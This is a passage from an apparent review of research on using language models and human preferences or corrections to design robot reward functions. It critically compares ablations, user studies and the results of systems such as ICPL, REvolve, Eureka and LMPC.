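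ICPL might also have done well because of GPT-4's training data. If the data included good rewards for standard simulator tasks, GPT-4 would eventually write one without any feedback. Yu and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater, a program that picks the best and worst candidates by their score on the task metric but doesn't show GPT-4 the scores. They then removed parts of the prompt one after another. In the last condition, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions, as many as ICPL writes in five rounds, with no feedback.

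| Feedback in the prompt | Ant | Humanoid | ShadowHand | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12.04 (1.69) | 9.23 (0.93) | 13.23 (1.88) | 25.03 (3.72) |
| Without traces of past winners | 10.50 (0.45) | 8.34 (0.60) | 10.77 (2.30) | 25.64 (9.46) |
| Also without differences between winners | 10.53 (0.39) | 9.42 (2.10) | 11.63 (1.25) | 23.74 (8.80) |
| Also without bad examples | 11.97 (0.71) | 8.21 (2.88) | 13.66 (1.83) | 25.39 (3.42) |
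| None | 9.35 (2.34) | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.48 (2.44) | 23.88 (7.91) |

The Ant and the Humanoid must run fast, and the two robot hands must turn an object to a series of target orientations. Each score is the best of five experiments, and the figure in brackets is the standard deviation across experiments.

Compared with no feedback, the full prompt raised the score by 40% on ShadowHand, 29% on the Ant and 11% on the Humanoid. The 5% gain on AllegroHand was far smaller than the spread between experiments. Feedback made no difference on three easier tasks (balancing a pole, balancing a ball and opening a cabinet), because GPT-4 could write a working reward for them straight away. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain ICPL's results on the harder tasks.

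The scores also rose from round to round on the Ant and ShadowHand, but Yu and colleagues plotted these two tasks because they had gained the most over the condition without feedback. In a Humanoid run that the paper prints in full, the best score of each round went from 5.80 to 6.11, 7.92, 8.13 and 8.23. Scores from five unrelated batches would be in rising order only once in 120 times. GPT-4 also raised the weight on speed steadily in this run, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then lowered it to 0.7 in the last round to make room for a new component that rewards an upright posture. The list of differences between past winners may have helped, since it shows the model the direction of the successful changes.

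The evidence for the separate parts of the prompt is much weaker. Removing more parts didn't always make the results worse, as it should if each part helped. On the Ant and ShadowHand, removing only the traces hurt the results more than removing the traces, the differences and the bad examples together. The version with only good examples did about as well as the full prompt on three of the four tasks in the table. It did worse on the Humanoid, and on the cabinet task, which isn't in the table, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.51. Yu and colleagues conclude that most of the components are useful, because the full prompt was among the top two on eight of nine tasks. With five experiments per condition and such large spreads, the ranking of the partial versions could easily be noise.

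The bad example lets the model compare the program the rater chose with the one the rater rejected. Without it, the model sees only the winning code. If the model inferred what the rater liked by comparing the two programs, removing the losing one should consistently hurt performance, but it didn't.

The condition without feedback doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences, because it also removes the component traces and GPT-4's chance to revise its code. A fairer control would keep the whole loop but choose the "good" and "bad" examples at random. Any improvement under that control would come from revising code with the help of the traces, and any further improvement in the full method would be due to the preferences. None of the ablations includes this control. They show that the loop as a whole beats writing 30 independent drafts, and they are consistent with the view that preferences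 work mainly by determining the parent.

Yu and colleagues also ran Eureka with six working candidates per round. ICPL's scores were similar, even though Eureka's prompt includes the actual task scores. This also suggests that exact scores add little beyond showing which candidate is best.

### Ties, mistakes and circular choices

A simulated rater always gives definite, consistent preferences. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out noise, intransitive preferences and cases where people can't rank the videos. Elo ratings and best-and-worst selection handle these problems quite differently.

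Ties are common early in a search, when most policies fall over or crash. REvolve's raters can declare a tie, which leaves the ratings unchanged if the two policies were rated equally. ICPL's volunteer has to name a best and a worst video even if all six look the same. Being forced to pick a best does little harm, since any of several equally good parents will do. Being forced to pick a worst is more of a problem, because the model is then shown a piece of code as a bad example when it may be no worse than the code labelled good. Any explanation the model finds for the difference will be wrong.

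Mistakes also have a larger effect in ICPL. In the session with the spinning humanoids, the six policies had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer chose the one with 4.52 because the two fastest robots ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare. That single choice decided which code the model revised, and the better code was dropped from the search.

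How often this happens depends on how reliable the rater is. If a rater picks the better of any two videos 80% of the time, and looks for the best of six by comparing the current favourite with each new video in turn, the best video is chosen only about half the time. Real raters will do better when one video is clearly ahead, and most of their mistakes will be between videos of similar quality, where a mistake matters less. In the humanoid session, the policies that the volunteer chose scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98 over the five rounds. The scores rose overall despite wrong choices in the first and fourth rounds.

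REvolve spreads the risk of a wrong verdict over more comparisons. With 200 comparisons and 16 new policies, each new policy takes part in about 12 comparisons if it always meets an old one, and about 25 if new policies meet only each other. A wrong verdict between two equally rated policies lowers the loser's rating by 16 points, which later results can correct. The ratings are still fairly noisy. With K at 32, even if a policy's driving never changes and its opponents' ratings stay fixed, its rating will vary around the proper value with a standard deviation of roughly 50 points. Whether a candidate within 50 points of its island's average survives therefore depends partly on luck.

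Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results. If A beats B and then loses to B, the two have identical records, but B ends up about 3 points ahead because its win came later. The program could avoid this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once. A smaller K would reduce the effect of order, but new policies would then take longer to reach their proper ratings.

Preferences can also be circular. A rater might prefer car A to car B for its smooth steering, B to C for its speed, and C to A because it keeps a safer distance. Groups can produce such circles even when each member is consistent, since a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. If all three cars start with an Elo rating of 1500 and each wins one of these comparisons, their ratings all end up within 2 points of 1500. The system treats the circle as a three-way tie, which is sensible,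 but the ratings don't show that people disagreed about what matters.

In ICPL, when a volunteer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the video they name as best depends on which pair they compare first. If they start with A and B, they keep A, then prefer C to A and name C the best. If they start with B and C, they keep B, then prefer A to B and name A the best. Either way, the model receives the winner as a good example, and the prompt doesn't indicate that the choice was arbitrary.

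ICPL does have the advantage of following one person's taste. REvolve's ten raters may want different things from a car, and the ratings combine their preferences into an average that might suit none of them. That average is probably what the designer wants for a shared standard such as acceptable driving, but probably not for a jump that should look right to a particular user.

The two systems also differ in what they keep. In every round, ICPL discards the code of four of its six candidates, including the runner-up. Even if a round goes badly, the next one builds on its winner, and the prompt includes only the traces of earlier winners and descriptions of their differences, not their code. The final comparison among the five winners can keep a bad late round from determining the result, but it doesn't resume abandoned lines of search. Yu and colleagues observed that ICPL's success depends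 on how varied the first six reward functions are, and they leave that variety to the language model. REvolve's islands preserve variety for longer but require many more comparisons.

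## How can a person correct reward parameters while the robot is moving?

In REvolve, a rater who dislikes the car's steering has to wait days for the next policy. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) avoids that wait because it doesn't train a policy. The language model only sets numbers in prepared reward terms, and a planner turns these terms into movement while the person watches.

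### Planning instead of training

A trained policy no longer uses the reward, so editing the reward code changes nothing until somebody trains again. Model-predictive control (MPC) uses the reward every time the robot acts:

1. The controller takes the robot's current state, such as the position and speed of each joint.
2. Starting from that state, it tries out short sequences of actions in a simulator and adds up the reward each one would earn.
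3. It sends the first action of the best sequence to the robot.
4. The robot moves, and the controller plans again from the new state.

If the target height changes between two plans, the second plan uses the new value. Constant replanning also helps the robot recover when its movements don't quite match the simulation.

Control engineers usually describe the same procedure as minimizing a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), the cost typically combines a task term, such as the distance to a goal, with penalties for aggressive actions.

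The search in step 2 has to be fast. Language to Rewards uses MuJoCo MPC, an open-source planner built on the MuJoCo simulator. For a simulated four-legged robot, it uses iLQG, which follows the derivatives of the reward and gives smooth, accurate motion. For a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand, it uses Predictive Sampling, which tries random variations of a plan and keeps the best. Random search works better for handling objects, because a tiny change in a finger's path can determine whether the object moves at all.

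### What "higher" changes

The reward always has the same form:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each residual rᵢ measures the gap between what the robot is doing and what it should be doing, and ψᵢ contains the residual's adjustable parameters, usually a target. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a nonnegative number, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the gap matters. Because of the minus sign, the reward is at most 0, which the robot earns when every gap is zero.

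For torso height, the residual is r = h − ψ, where h is the actual height and ψ is the desired height. In the experiments, n squares the residual, so the height term is −w(h − ψ)².

Suppose a robot dog is standing with its torso at the target height of 0.3 metres, and the height term has a weight of 1. The term is then 0. The user types "higher", and the language model raises the target to 0.4. Until the torso moves, the term is −1 × (0.3 − 0.4)² = −0.01. Plans now score better the closer they bring the torso to 0.4. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Language to Rewards, includes almost the same exchange as an example in its prompt. The user wants the dog to stand "a bit taller", and the reply changes the target height to 0.4.

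Raising the weight instead would have done nothing, because the gap it multiplies was already zero. Weights matter only when terms conflict. If the other terms pull the torso towards 0.3 as strongly as the height term pulls it towards 0.4, it settles at 0.35. Tripling the weight on height moves it to 0.375, but no weight can take it past 0.4. So when a person says "higher", the right correction is a new target if the robot has reached the old one, and a larger weight if other terms are holding it back.

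In Language to Rewards, the language model mostly changes targets. Yu and colleagues chose default weights that give the terms about the same magnitude, and the model can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. In the later system, some functions also accept a weight. In one example from the prompt for a two-armed robot, the user asks the robot to let go of a cube, and the reply sets the weight to zero on the term that keeps the gripper close to the cube.

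### From a sentence to parameters

Language to Rewards uses GPT-4 twice for each message. The first call describes the motion by filling in a template. For the robot dog, the template has slots for torso height and tilt, direction, and speed, with optional lines for how each foot lifts, swings and steps. GPT-4 gets no examples in this call and relies on its prior knowledge of how animals and robots move. The second call translates the description into code that may use only a few prepared functions, such as one that sets all the targets for the torso.

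The first step helps because GPT-4 can describe a motion in words more reliably than it can write a reward for a particular robot. When Yu and colleagues removed it and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often included a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. This omission probably causes problems for a planner that simulates only a short stretch of time. If no short sequence of actions moves the drawer, they all earn the same reward for it, and the planner has no basis for choosing one that brings the hand closer.

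To demonstrate live correction, the researchers taught the simulated dog to moonwalk in four messages. They first asked it to stand up on its back legs. In the second message, they asked it to leave the height of its front paws to the controller instead of keeping them at a certain height. They then asked for a moonwalk in this pose. GPT-4 evidently got that wrong, because in the fourth message they explained that in a moonwalk the robot walks backward while its feet swing as if they were moving forward. They also asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second.

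The second message removes a constraint. In the fourth, the user translates a dance move into two quantities that the reward can express, a backward velocity for the torso and a forward swing for the feet. The word "moonwalk" was in GPT-4's vocabulary, but the user had to do the translation. The user also knew that some things could be left to a controller, which a layperson might not know.

In the paper's other demonstration, the robot hand put an apple in a drawer. The four messages were instructions to open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go and move away, and close the drawer. Each reply begins by resetting the reward, so the messages are separate commands and none corrects a motion.

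The paper has no user study, and these two demonstrations are its only results on interactive use. In its main evaluation, the system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, a baseline in which the language model calls ready-made skills. But 15 of the 17 tasks consist of a single instruction, and the other two have scripted follow-ups. In one, the dog lifts a paw and then lifts it "even higher". In the other, it lifts two paws in turn and then spins. For each task, the researchers generated ten pieces of reward code and ran each one 50 times. The results show that the language model can turn an instruction into a workable reward, but not that people can fix a bad motion by talking to it.

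### Thirty-five people teach five robots

Liang and colleagues tested that with 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers. Of the 29 whose background the paper reports, about half had a technical education, and none rated their familiarity with machine-learning models above 3 out of 5. The participants taught 78 tasks to five simulated robots: a robot dog, a mobile robot with one arm, two different pairs of arms, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The tasks ranged from "sit" to plugging in a connector.

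Each session began with a randomly chosen robot and task. The user typed a message, ran the returned code, watched the robot and typed feedback on what it did. A message and the code returned for it make up one chat turn. The median turn took 56 seconds, most of which users spent watching the robot. Users clicked a button when they thought the robot had done the task, so success in this study means that the user was satisfied. A session failed if the user hadn't clicked the button after seven turns.

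Unlike Language to Rewards, the system uses a single prompt to produce both the description and the code, with the description as comments between the lines of code, and it can chain several rewards. To hand an apple from one gripper to the other, for example, the code rewards lifting the apple, waits until it is 0.25 metres up, and then rewards bringing it to the second gripper.

With the original language model, PaLM 2-S, users succeeded in 39.4% of sessions on 27 tasks set aside for testing. The researchers then compared two ways of fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on 299 successful sessions with other tasks. LMPC-Skip learns to predict the final, correct code directly from the conversation so far. LMPC-Rollouts learns to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the user will type next. When a message arrives, it generates eight possible continuations, picks the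 one that reaches success in the fewest turns, and returns the first piece of code from it.

LMPC stands for "language model predictive control" and is easy to confuse with the robot's own MPC. The robot's planner simulates sequences of movements and executes the first action of the best one. LMPC-Rollouts applies the same idea to a conversation by predicting future messages and code and using the first reply of the shortest successful exchange. The robot's planner works the same way whichever language model writes the reward.

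The researchers also tested retrieval, which leaves PaLM 2-S unchanged but adds similar successful examples to its prompt. The table shows the results on the 27 unseen tasks. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of sessions not solved in the first turn that users solved later.

| Model | Success | Solved in one turn | Solved in two or more turns | Turns per successful session | Follow-up turns rated good | Rescued after a failed first turn |
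|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 | 18.1% | 27% |
| Retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 | 20.9% | 33% |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 | 24.7% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 | 26.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 26.9 percentage points, but 17.3 of those points, nearly two thirds, came from sessions that the first reply solved without any correction. Some of the gain may have come from code that runs more often, since the share of sessions with invalid code fell from 17.4% to 7.8%.

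Users' corrections also worked more often with LMPC-Rollouts. They solved almost half of the sessions that the first reply hadn't, compared with about a quarter with PaLM 2-S. The real improvement may be larger, since a model that solves more tasks with its first reply probably leaves harder ones for later turns. LMPC-Skip had the best first replies but was not much better than PaLM 2-S at using feedback afterwards, which makes sense for a model that never trained on the intermediate steps. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first reply and LMPC-Rollouts for the rest.

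The average number of turns in successful sessions fell from 2.4 to 1.9, but this average drops whenever more of those sessions succeed on the first turn. Excluding one-turn successes, the published figures imply a fall from about 3.5 turns to about 2.9, so users did need fewer corrections.

Even so, people rated only about a quarter of the follow-up replies as good after fine-tuning. Rating was optional, so the rest weren't necessarily bad, but replies that ignored feedback remained common. A language model that sorted the failures found replies that didn't respond to the user in 11.3% of LMPC-Rollouts sessions, down from 16.8%. ROSETTA reports the same fault with unusually worded comments.

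Practice is unlikely to explain the gains. Users didn't know which model they were talking to, and their success with the original model hardly changed between the first and second half of the study. Fine-tuning with LMPC-Rollouts on only three of the robots also raised success on the other two by 31.5 points. A second round of fine-tuning on newly collected sessions brought no further improvement.

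The model also seems to do better when it imitates the most successful users. During fine-tuning, the researchers gave the sessions of the top ten users a common label, and afterwards the model always predicted as if one of them were typing. Without the label, success with LMPC-Rollouts on unseen tasks fell by 10.5 points in a test on two of the robots. Many of the top users said they began with short, plain instructions and added detail only if the robot got it wrong. They also used fewer exact numbers than the others, so raters may not need to give precise figures, though the paper describes its analysis of teaching styles as preliminary.

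### On real robots

Liang and colleagues repeated eight tasks on hardware, with four sessions per task on the robot dog and five on the mobile arm. The average success rate was 53.8% with PaLM 2-S and 75% with LMPC-Rollouts, the fine-tuned version. Successful sessions took an average of 2.9 turns with either model. The dog learned to trot in one of four sessions with PaLM 2-S and in all four with LMPC-Rollouts. With so few sessions, one success changes a task's rate by 25 points on the dog and 20 on the arm.

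The language model didn't cause every failure. With either model, the real arm knocked over a can in only one session out of five, although it succeeded in most or all simulated sessions. The real arm moved too slowly to topple the can. Rewording the request wouldn't help much, because the reward already describes the right task and the simulator's physics are slightly wrong.

Neither real robot ran the planner live. For the arm, the system copied the scene into the simulator, planned the whole motion there and sent the finished plan to the robot, so the arm couldn't react if an object moved. The robot dog needs new commands 50 times a second from a small onboard computer. The researchers therefore trained a policy to imitate the planner under many random settings of the reward parameters. The policy takes the parameters as input, so a user can still change the target height without retraining.

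That policy is reliable only for the kinds of motion it was trained on. The dog could hop, but it often tripped after a few hops when it had to turn at the same time. Both models succeeded in one session out of four. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the policy's training, which had not included such agile motions.

### Ranking gaits instead of describing them

A policy that takes reward parameters as an input also makes it practical to show people several alternatives. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) trained such a policy for a small four-legged robot. Its five reward parameters are the forward speed, the pitch of the body, and a value for each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding). The robot uses the gait with the highest value.

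The user describes a behavior, such as "happy" or "nervous". GPT-4 proposes four different settings of the five numbers. For "happy", these include trotting and bounding at various speeds and pitches. The robot performs all four, and the user ranks them from best to worst. A program then looks for the setting that best explains the ranking, using the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the total reward of a motion under a given setting, the probability that the user prefers motion 1 to motion 2 is:

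P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The program adjusts the five numbers to make the user's choices as probable as possible. The result can lie between the four proposals, so the robot may end up with a gait that nobody has seen yet.

Ranking four motions gives only six pairwise comparisons. Clark and colleagues get more by assuming that a user who prefers one motion to another also prefers any short piece of the first to any short piece of the second. This assumption is reasonable for a steady trot but would fail for a behavior that builds up to something, such as a bow.

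ICPL relies on the language model to work out what a person's choices mean, and its experiments give little sign that the model does. Clark and colleagues' method instead uses an optimizer to fit the reward parameters directly to the choices. The method needs reward terms with usable derivatives, and they expect it to need more feedback as the number of parameters grows.

Two small studies tested the method. In the first, a program ranked the proposals using settings that an expert had chosen for each emotion. Eleven people then compared videos of five emotional behaviors and preferred the method's result to the alternatives 76% of the time. In the second study, five people each described two behaviors of their own and ranked the proposals themselves. They preferred the method's result 77% of the time.

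The second study also compared ranking with repeated verbal correction. Participants rated how well the robot matched what they had in mind on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4's first attempt scored 3.9 on average, and the score rose to 4.2 after participants had watched it and typed further feedback. With one ranking of four GPT-4 proposals, the score was 5.5. Learning from a ranking of four random settings instead of GPT-4's proposals scored 4.0, so the method needed both the language model and the ranking.

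The comparison covered five people and ten behaviors, so it is weak evidence about the size of the difference, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Most people don't know what pacing is or what step frequency they want, so they can't ask for it, but they can still recognize which gait looks nervous. The comparison doesn't extend to requests like "higher", which name a quantity and a direction and would be slower to express through a ranking.

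### Nudging and talking at once

Physical correction can also compensate for vague words. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person turns the steering wheel of a simulated car while speaking. The car plans with model predictive control (MPC), and its reward is a weighted sum of up to six features, such as distance to traffic cones, distance to puddles and position in the lane.

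A nudge on its own is ambiguous. If the driver steers away from a cone and towards a puddle, a program that learns only from the wheel might conclude that the driver likes puddles. "Stay away from the cones" settles what the driver meant, but not how far away to stay. QuickLAP combines the two signals to update the weight θ of each feature:

new θ = θ + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the nudge changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the remark. The more confident the language model is in that change, the smaller σ² is. Λ is large for features that the remark doesn't concern, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

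For a feature with Λ = 1, suppose the nudge alone would change the weight by 0.4 and the language model outputs a change of 1.0. With a clear remark, σ² might be 0.1, and the weight changes by (0.04 + 1.0) / 1.1, or about 0.95, which is close to the language model's value. With a vague "stay away!", σ² might be 9, and the weight changes by (3.6 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.46, which is close to the nudge's value.

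In a driving study with 15 non-experts, the combined method learned weights closer to the intended ones than either the nudge or the language model's suggestion alone, and participants ranked it above both. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable than learning from nudges alone. Participants had first watched the driving they were supposed to teach, so the study tested whether they could convey a known goal, not discover what they wanted.

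Their remarks were messier than the simulated ones. Some asked for things that match no single feature, such as moving to the right lane. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", which the language model interpreted correctly because the scene contained a cone but no coin. Including the nudge in the update helped only with these ordinary users. In the earlier simulations and in a pilot study with 12 experts, language alone had done about as well as language with the nudge.

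Each correction took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to record, transcribe and interpret. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 30 to 60 metres in that time, so a remark about one cone takes effect around the next. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring the delay below a second.

### Approving a change before it happens

A robot that acts on every remark can act on one it has misunderstood, so *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) adds a confirmation step. When a passenger in a simulated car makes a remark, GPT-4o-mini sets a target speed and six weights, each on a scale of 1 to 10. It then describes the change in everyday language, and the planner gets the new values only after the passenger agrees.

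When a passenger said "I'm feeling dizzy", the language model set the penalties on acceleration and fast steering to 7. For a passenger who was very late, it set them to 2 and 3 and doubled the target speed from 10 to 20 metres per second. These choices are sensible, but their effect on the drive was less clear. In its explanation for the dizzy passenger, the model said the car would turn more gently and avoid sudden acceleration. In the simulated merge that followed, average acceleration was 0.25 metres per second squared and average steering rate was 0.67. Both were slightly lower, at 0.22 and 0.62, after the passenger reported feeling better and asked for normal driving. Surrounding traffic limits what the car can do, and a more cautious car may have to react to it more often.

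The confirmation step can catch a request that the language model misunderstood, but the passenger approves only a description of the motion. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used scripted passengers in these tests and ran no user study.

They also had the language model set the weights from a description of the traffic situation. In one description, the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. Live corrections take effect just as quickly when they are wrong, and the car crashed when they applied the resulting weights before it had merged. The planner has a very large penalty for paths with a high probability of collision, which the language model cannot change, but this did not prevent the crash.

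### What live correction cannot change

All of these systems adjust numbers in reward terms that somebody has already written. When Eureka's rater complained about a squat jump, GPT-4 could add a bonus for alternating legs, but a language model that may only set existing targets has to find the nearest available quantity or fail. The restriction also helps, because a prepared height term does measure height, while several of Eureka's new terms didn't measure what their names described. Yu and colleagues deliberately gave up some flexibility for stability, and they had to design a separate template for each type of robot.

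Planning requires a simulator that contains the robot and everything it touches, and enough computing power to run it many times. Liang and colleagues gave each user a machine with 128 processor cores. Even so, they had to slow the simulation to 25% of real speed for one pair of arms and to 15% for the arm with the three-fingered hand. Users spent much of each turn watching the robot while the planner searched for a solution, which makes it harder to tell whether the reward is bad or the planner just hasn't found the solution yet.

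The planner also found motions that worked only in simulation, such as flicking objects across the workspace and juggling them into position. These motions satisfied the reward, but the real hardware couldn't perform them. Before letting their real arm push and grasp objects, Yu and colleagues added a term that penalizes fast movements. A person who sees only the simulation might approve a motion that the robot can't perform.

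Some instructions are also hard to translate into reward parameters. Yu and colleagues say their system would struggle with "walk gracefully" because grace corresponds to no particular height or speed. The user could try "slower" and "smoother" instead, but would be searching the parameters by hand and guessing the direction each time.

The search also has only one candidate at a time, because each correction overwrites the current parameters and leaves no other setting for comparison. A user who starts with a crouching gait will probably end up with a better version of that gait. LMPC-Rollouts generates eight continuations, but the program picks one by predicted length and the user never sees the other seven. Clark and colleagues show four candidates, but only once, with no second generation. Live correction is therefore closer to adjusting a machine than to evolution. Having one candidate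 does less harm here than in a critique loop, because a user who regrets a change can reverse it within about a minute, but someone still has to think of the alternative.

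## Do policies chosen by people come out better than policies chosen by a metric?

In the Eureka, REvolve and ICPL papers, every vote on finished policies favoured the ones that people had guided. Scores on hand-written metrics are less consistent. The human-guided policy scored worse than its metric-guided rival in Eureka and better in REvolve. In ICPL it mostly scored between a metric-guided search and a search with no feedback. The experiments differ in how many policies they trained, what text the language model received and who picked the winner, so their results are not all directly comparable.

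### A slower humanoid that most people preferred

Ma and colleagues compared a humanoid trained using four human comments with the best humanoid from Eureka's automatic search. Twenty graduate and undergraduate students who weren't involved in the research watched one video of each in random order and said which they preferred. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

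The human-guided policy scored lower on the task metric, which is speed. This is not surprising, since none of the four comments mentioned speed. Most viewers evidently cared about something the metric doesn't measure.

It is less clear whether the comments improved the gait at any given speed. Slow running tends to look steadier than fast running, and the students had no metric-guided humanoid of the same speed for comparison. The amount of search also differed, with 400 pieces of reward code in the automatic search and five in the conversation. More search should improve the metric score, but it may make the gait worse, because picking the fastest of hundreds of humanoids favours any trick that adds speed, however odd it looks. A metric-guided search with five candidates might have produced a more natural runner.

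Each side also had only one policy. If the students had no preference, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur only about 4% of the time, so a large majority probably reflects a shared preference, but only between these two videos. Another rater's comments or another automatic run could have produced a different policy, and recruiting more students would not have reduced that uncertainty.

### REvolve and Eureka, with and without raters

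Hazra and colleagues ran a more balanced comparison. They tested a human-feedback version and an automatic version of both REvolve and Eureka on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Their human-feedback version of Eureka trains 16 candidates per generation, unlike the one-candidate conversation described above. Raters' scores determine the best candidate, and their comments go into the next prompt. The automatic versions select by the hand-written metric. All four searches train the same number of policies for the same length of time.

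Raters who had not taken part in the searches then compared the best policies in pairs. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings. The last column gives the human version's expected share of wins, calculated from the rating gap, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Task | Search | With raters | Automatic | Gap | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | REvolve | 1575 | 1529 | 46 | 57% |
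| Driving | Eureka | 1499 | 1411 | 88 | 62% |
| Humanoid | REvolve | 1586 | 1514 | 72 | 60% |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 1557 | 1434 | 123 | 67% |
| Robot hand | REvolve | 1594 | 1524 | 70 | 60% |
| Robot hand | Eureka | 1522 | 1443 | 79 | 61% |

The human version won in all six rows, but not by much. A viewer comparing REvolve's two cars would pick the human version only 57% of the time.

Even these percentages are rough, because Hazra and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the fresh raters made. A new policy that beats six opponents in a row, all rated 1500, reaches 1586, the rating of the human-guided REvolve humanoid. A policy could also hold that rating after hundreds of comparisons by winning about 62% of them against average opponents. The first policy might be far better than its rivals and the second only slightly better, even though their ratings are the same. If the raters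 made few comparisons, the ratings could not move far from 1500, so the table may understate the real differences.

Each rating also varies by chance by roughly 50 points, so the gap between two of them can easily be off by 70. The 46-point gap on driving could be noise. All six rows favour the human version, which is better evidence than the size of any one gap. If each row were a coin flip, that would happen only once in 64 times, although the rows aren't fully independent, since the policies for each task played in the same pool.

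In the same ratings, adding human feedback raised scores by about 80 points, averaged over the six pairs, while switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's evolutionary search raised them by about 76. Hazra and colleagues conclude that combining the two is crucial, but human feedback added more to Eureka (97 points on average) than to REvolve (63). If that difference is real, a better search makes up for some of the missing human feedback.

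Eureka's automatic version did surprisingly badly with these viewers. It rated only 14 to 28 points above the experts' hand-written rewards, which corresponds to winning about 52% to 54% of comparisons, even though it clearly outperformed them on the metrics.

### Winning on the rival's metric

In REvolve, the best human-guided policies outscored the best automatic ones on the task metric, even though only the automatic search optimised that metric. They scored 0.84 against 0.81 on driving, 5.67 against 4.71 on the humanoid, and 0.81 against 0.64 on the robot hand. The humanoid score is average forward velocity, so the human-guided humanoid ran 20% faster. For the hand, the scores correspond to opening the door in about 183 steps instead of 302, if every attempt succeeded. The human-guided version of Eureka also outscored the automatic version.

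A human-guided search can do well on these metrics because the raters didn't have to discover the goal. In both versions, GPT-4's prompt stated that speed was the measure of success for the humanoid and that the hand should open the door as fast as possible. Since both versions included this information, it doesn't explain why the human-guided version did better.

The extra text in the human version's prompts might explain the difference. These prompts contain the same training statistics as the automatic ones, plus the raters' comments. In an example from the paper, raters had marked a car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns as satisfactory, but its steering as not smooth enough. GPT-4 responded by squaring the variation in steering inside the smoothness bonus, which penalised small corrections less and jerky movements more. The edit was sensible, and new raters may well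 have noticed the result. But the driving metric has no term for smoothness, so the edit could raise the score only indirectly. The favourable marks may have done more to raise the score, because they showed GPT-4 which components to leave alone.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that human-guided Eureka kept up with automatic REvolve on the humanoid and hand tasks because the automatic feedback there was sparse. The metrics for those tasks reflect little more than speed, while the driving metric combines several factors. This explanation also fits the margins between human-guided and automatic REvolve, which were small on driving and larger on the other two tasks.

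The metrics could make this worse by giving no credit for partial success. A humanoid that falls at step 990 of 1,000 scores 0 for that run, the same as one that falls immediately. A hand that turns the latch and pulls the door halfway open also scores 0. Raters can see which failure was closer to success and keep its reward code in the search, which gives them a basis for selection that the metric lacks early on, when most policies fail. A metric with partial credit might remove much of the difference.

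Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice because training took so much computation, and mistakes in the winning reward code suggest that chance played a considerable part. In REvolve's best driving reward, as printed in the paper, the speed term has the wrong sign. The car earns about 0.24 points per step for driving at the ideal speed of 9.75 metres per second, but about 1.76 points for any speed outside the target band that is at least 4.5 metres per second. The code then caps the total at 1, so at those speeds the car gets the maximum reward regardless of how it steers or where on the road it is, unless it crashes. The printed reward for the robot hand has a similar mistake and gives slightly more when the palm is farther from the door handle.

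The speed term has the right sign in the automatic version's best driving reward, yet that car scored lower. If the printed code is the code that ran, the raters' feedback can hardly explain the 0.03 advantage on driving. Luck is a weaker explanation for the results as a whole, since the human-feedback versions of both searches beat the automatic ones on all three tasks.

The choice of winner could also have favoured the human-guided search. Hazra and colleagues report the scores of the "best-performing" rewards, which for this search could mean the policy with the highest Elo rating or the one with the highest metric score. If they used the metric score, the metric helped choose the human-guided winner at the end of the search.

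A small advantage on the driving metric is also weak evidence of better driving. Hazra and colleagues retrained a car with REvolve's reward in an environment with heavier traffic, where it lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps. It still scored 0.68, while a human driver who completed all 1,000 steps scored 0.75.

### Real raters, simulated raters and no feedback

ICPL's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of selection. Yu and colleagues tested the loop with a simulated rater, without feedback, and, on five of the tasks, with volunteers. The volunteers had no experience with the tasks and each worked on only one, so a difference in results between two tasks may come from the people rather than the tasks.

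| Task | No feedback | Simulated rater | Real rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0195 (0.09) | −0.0183 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
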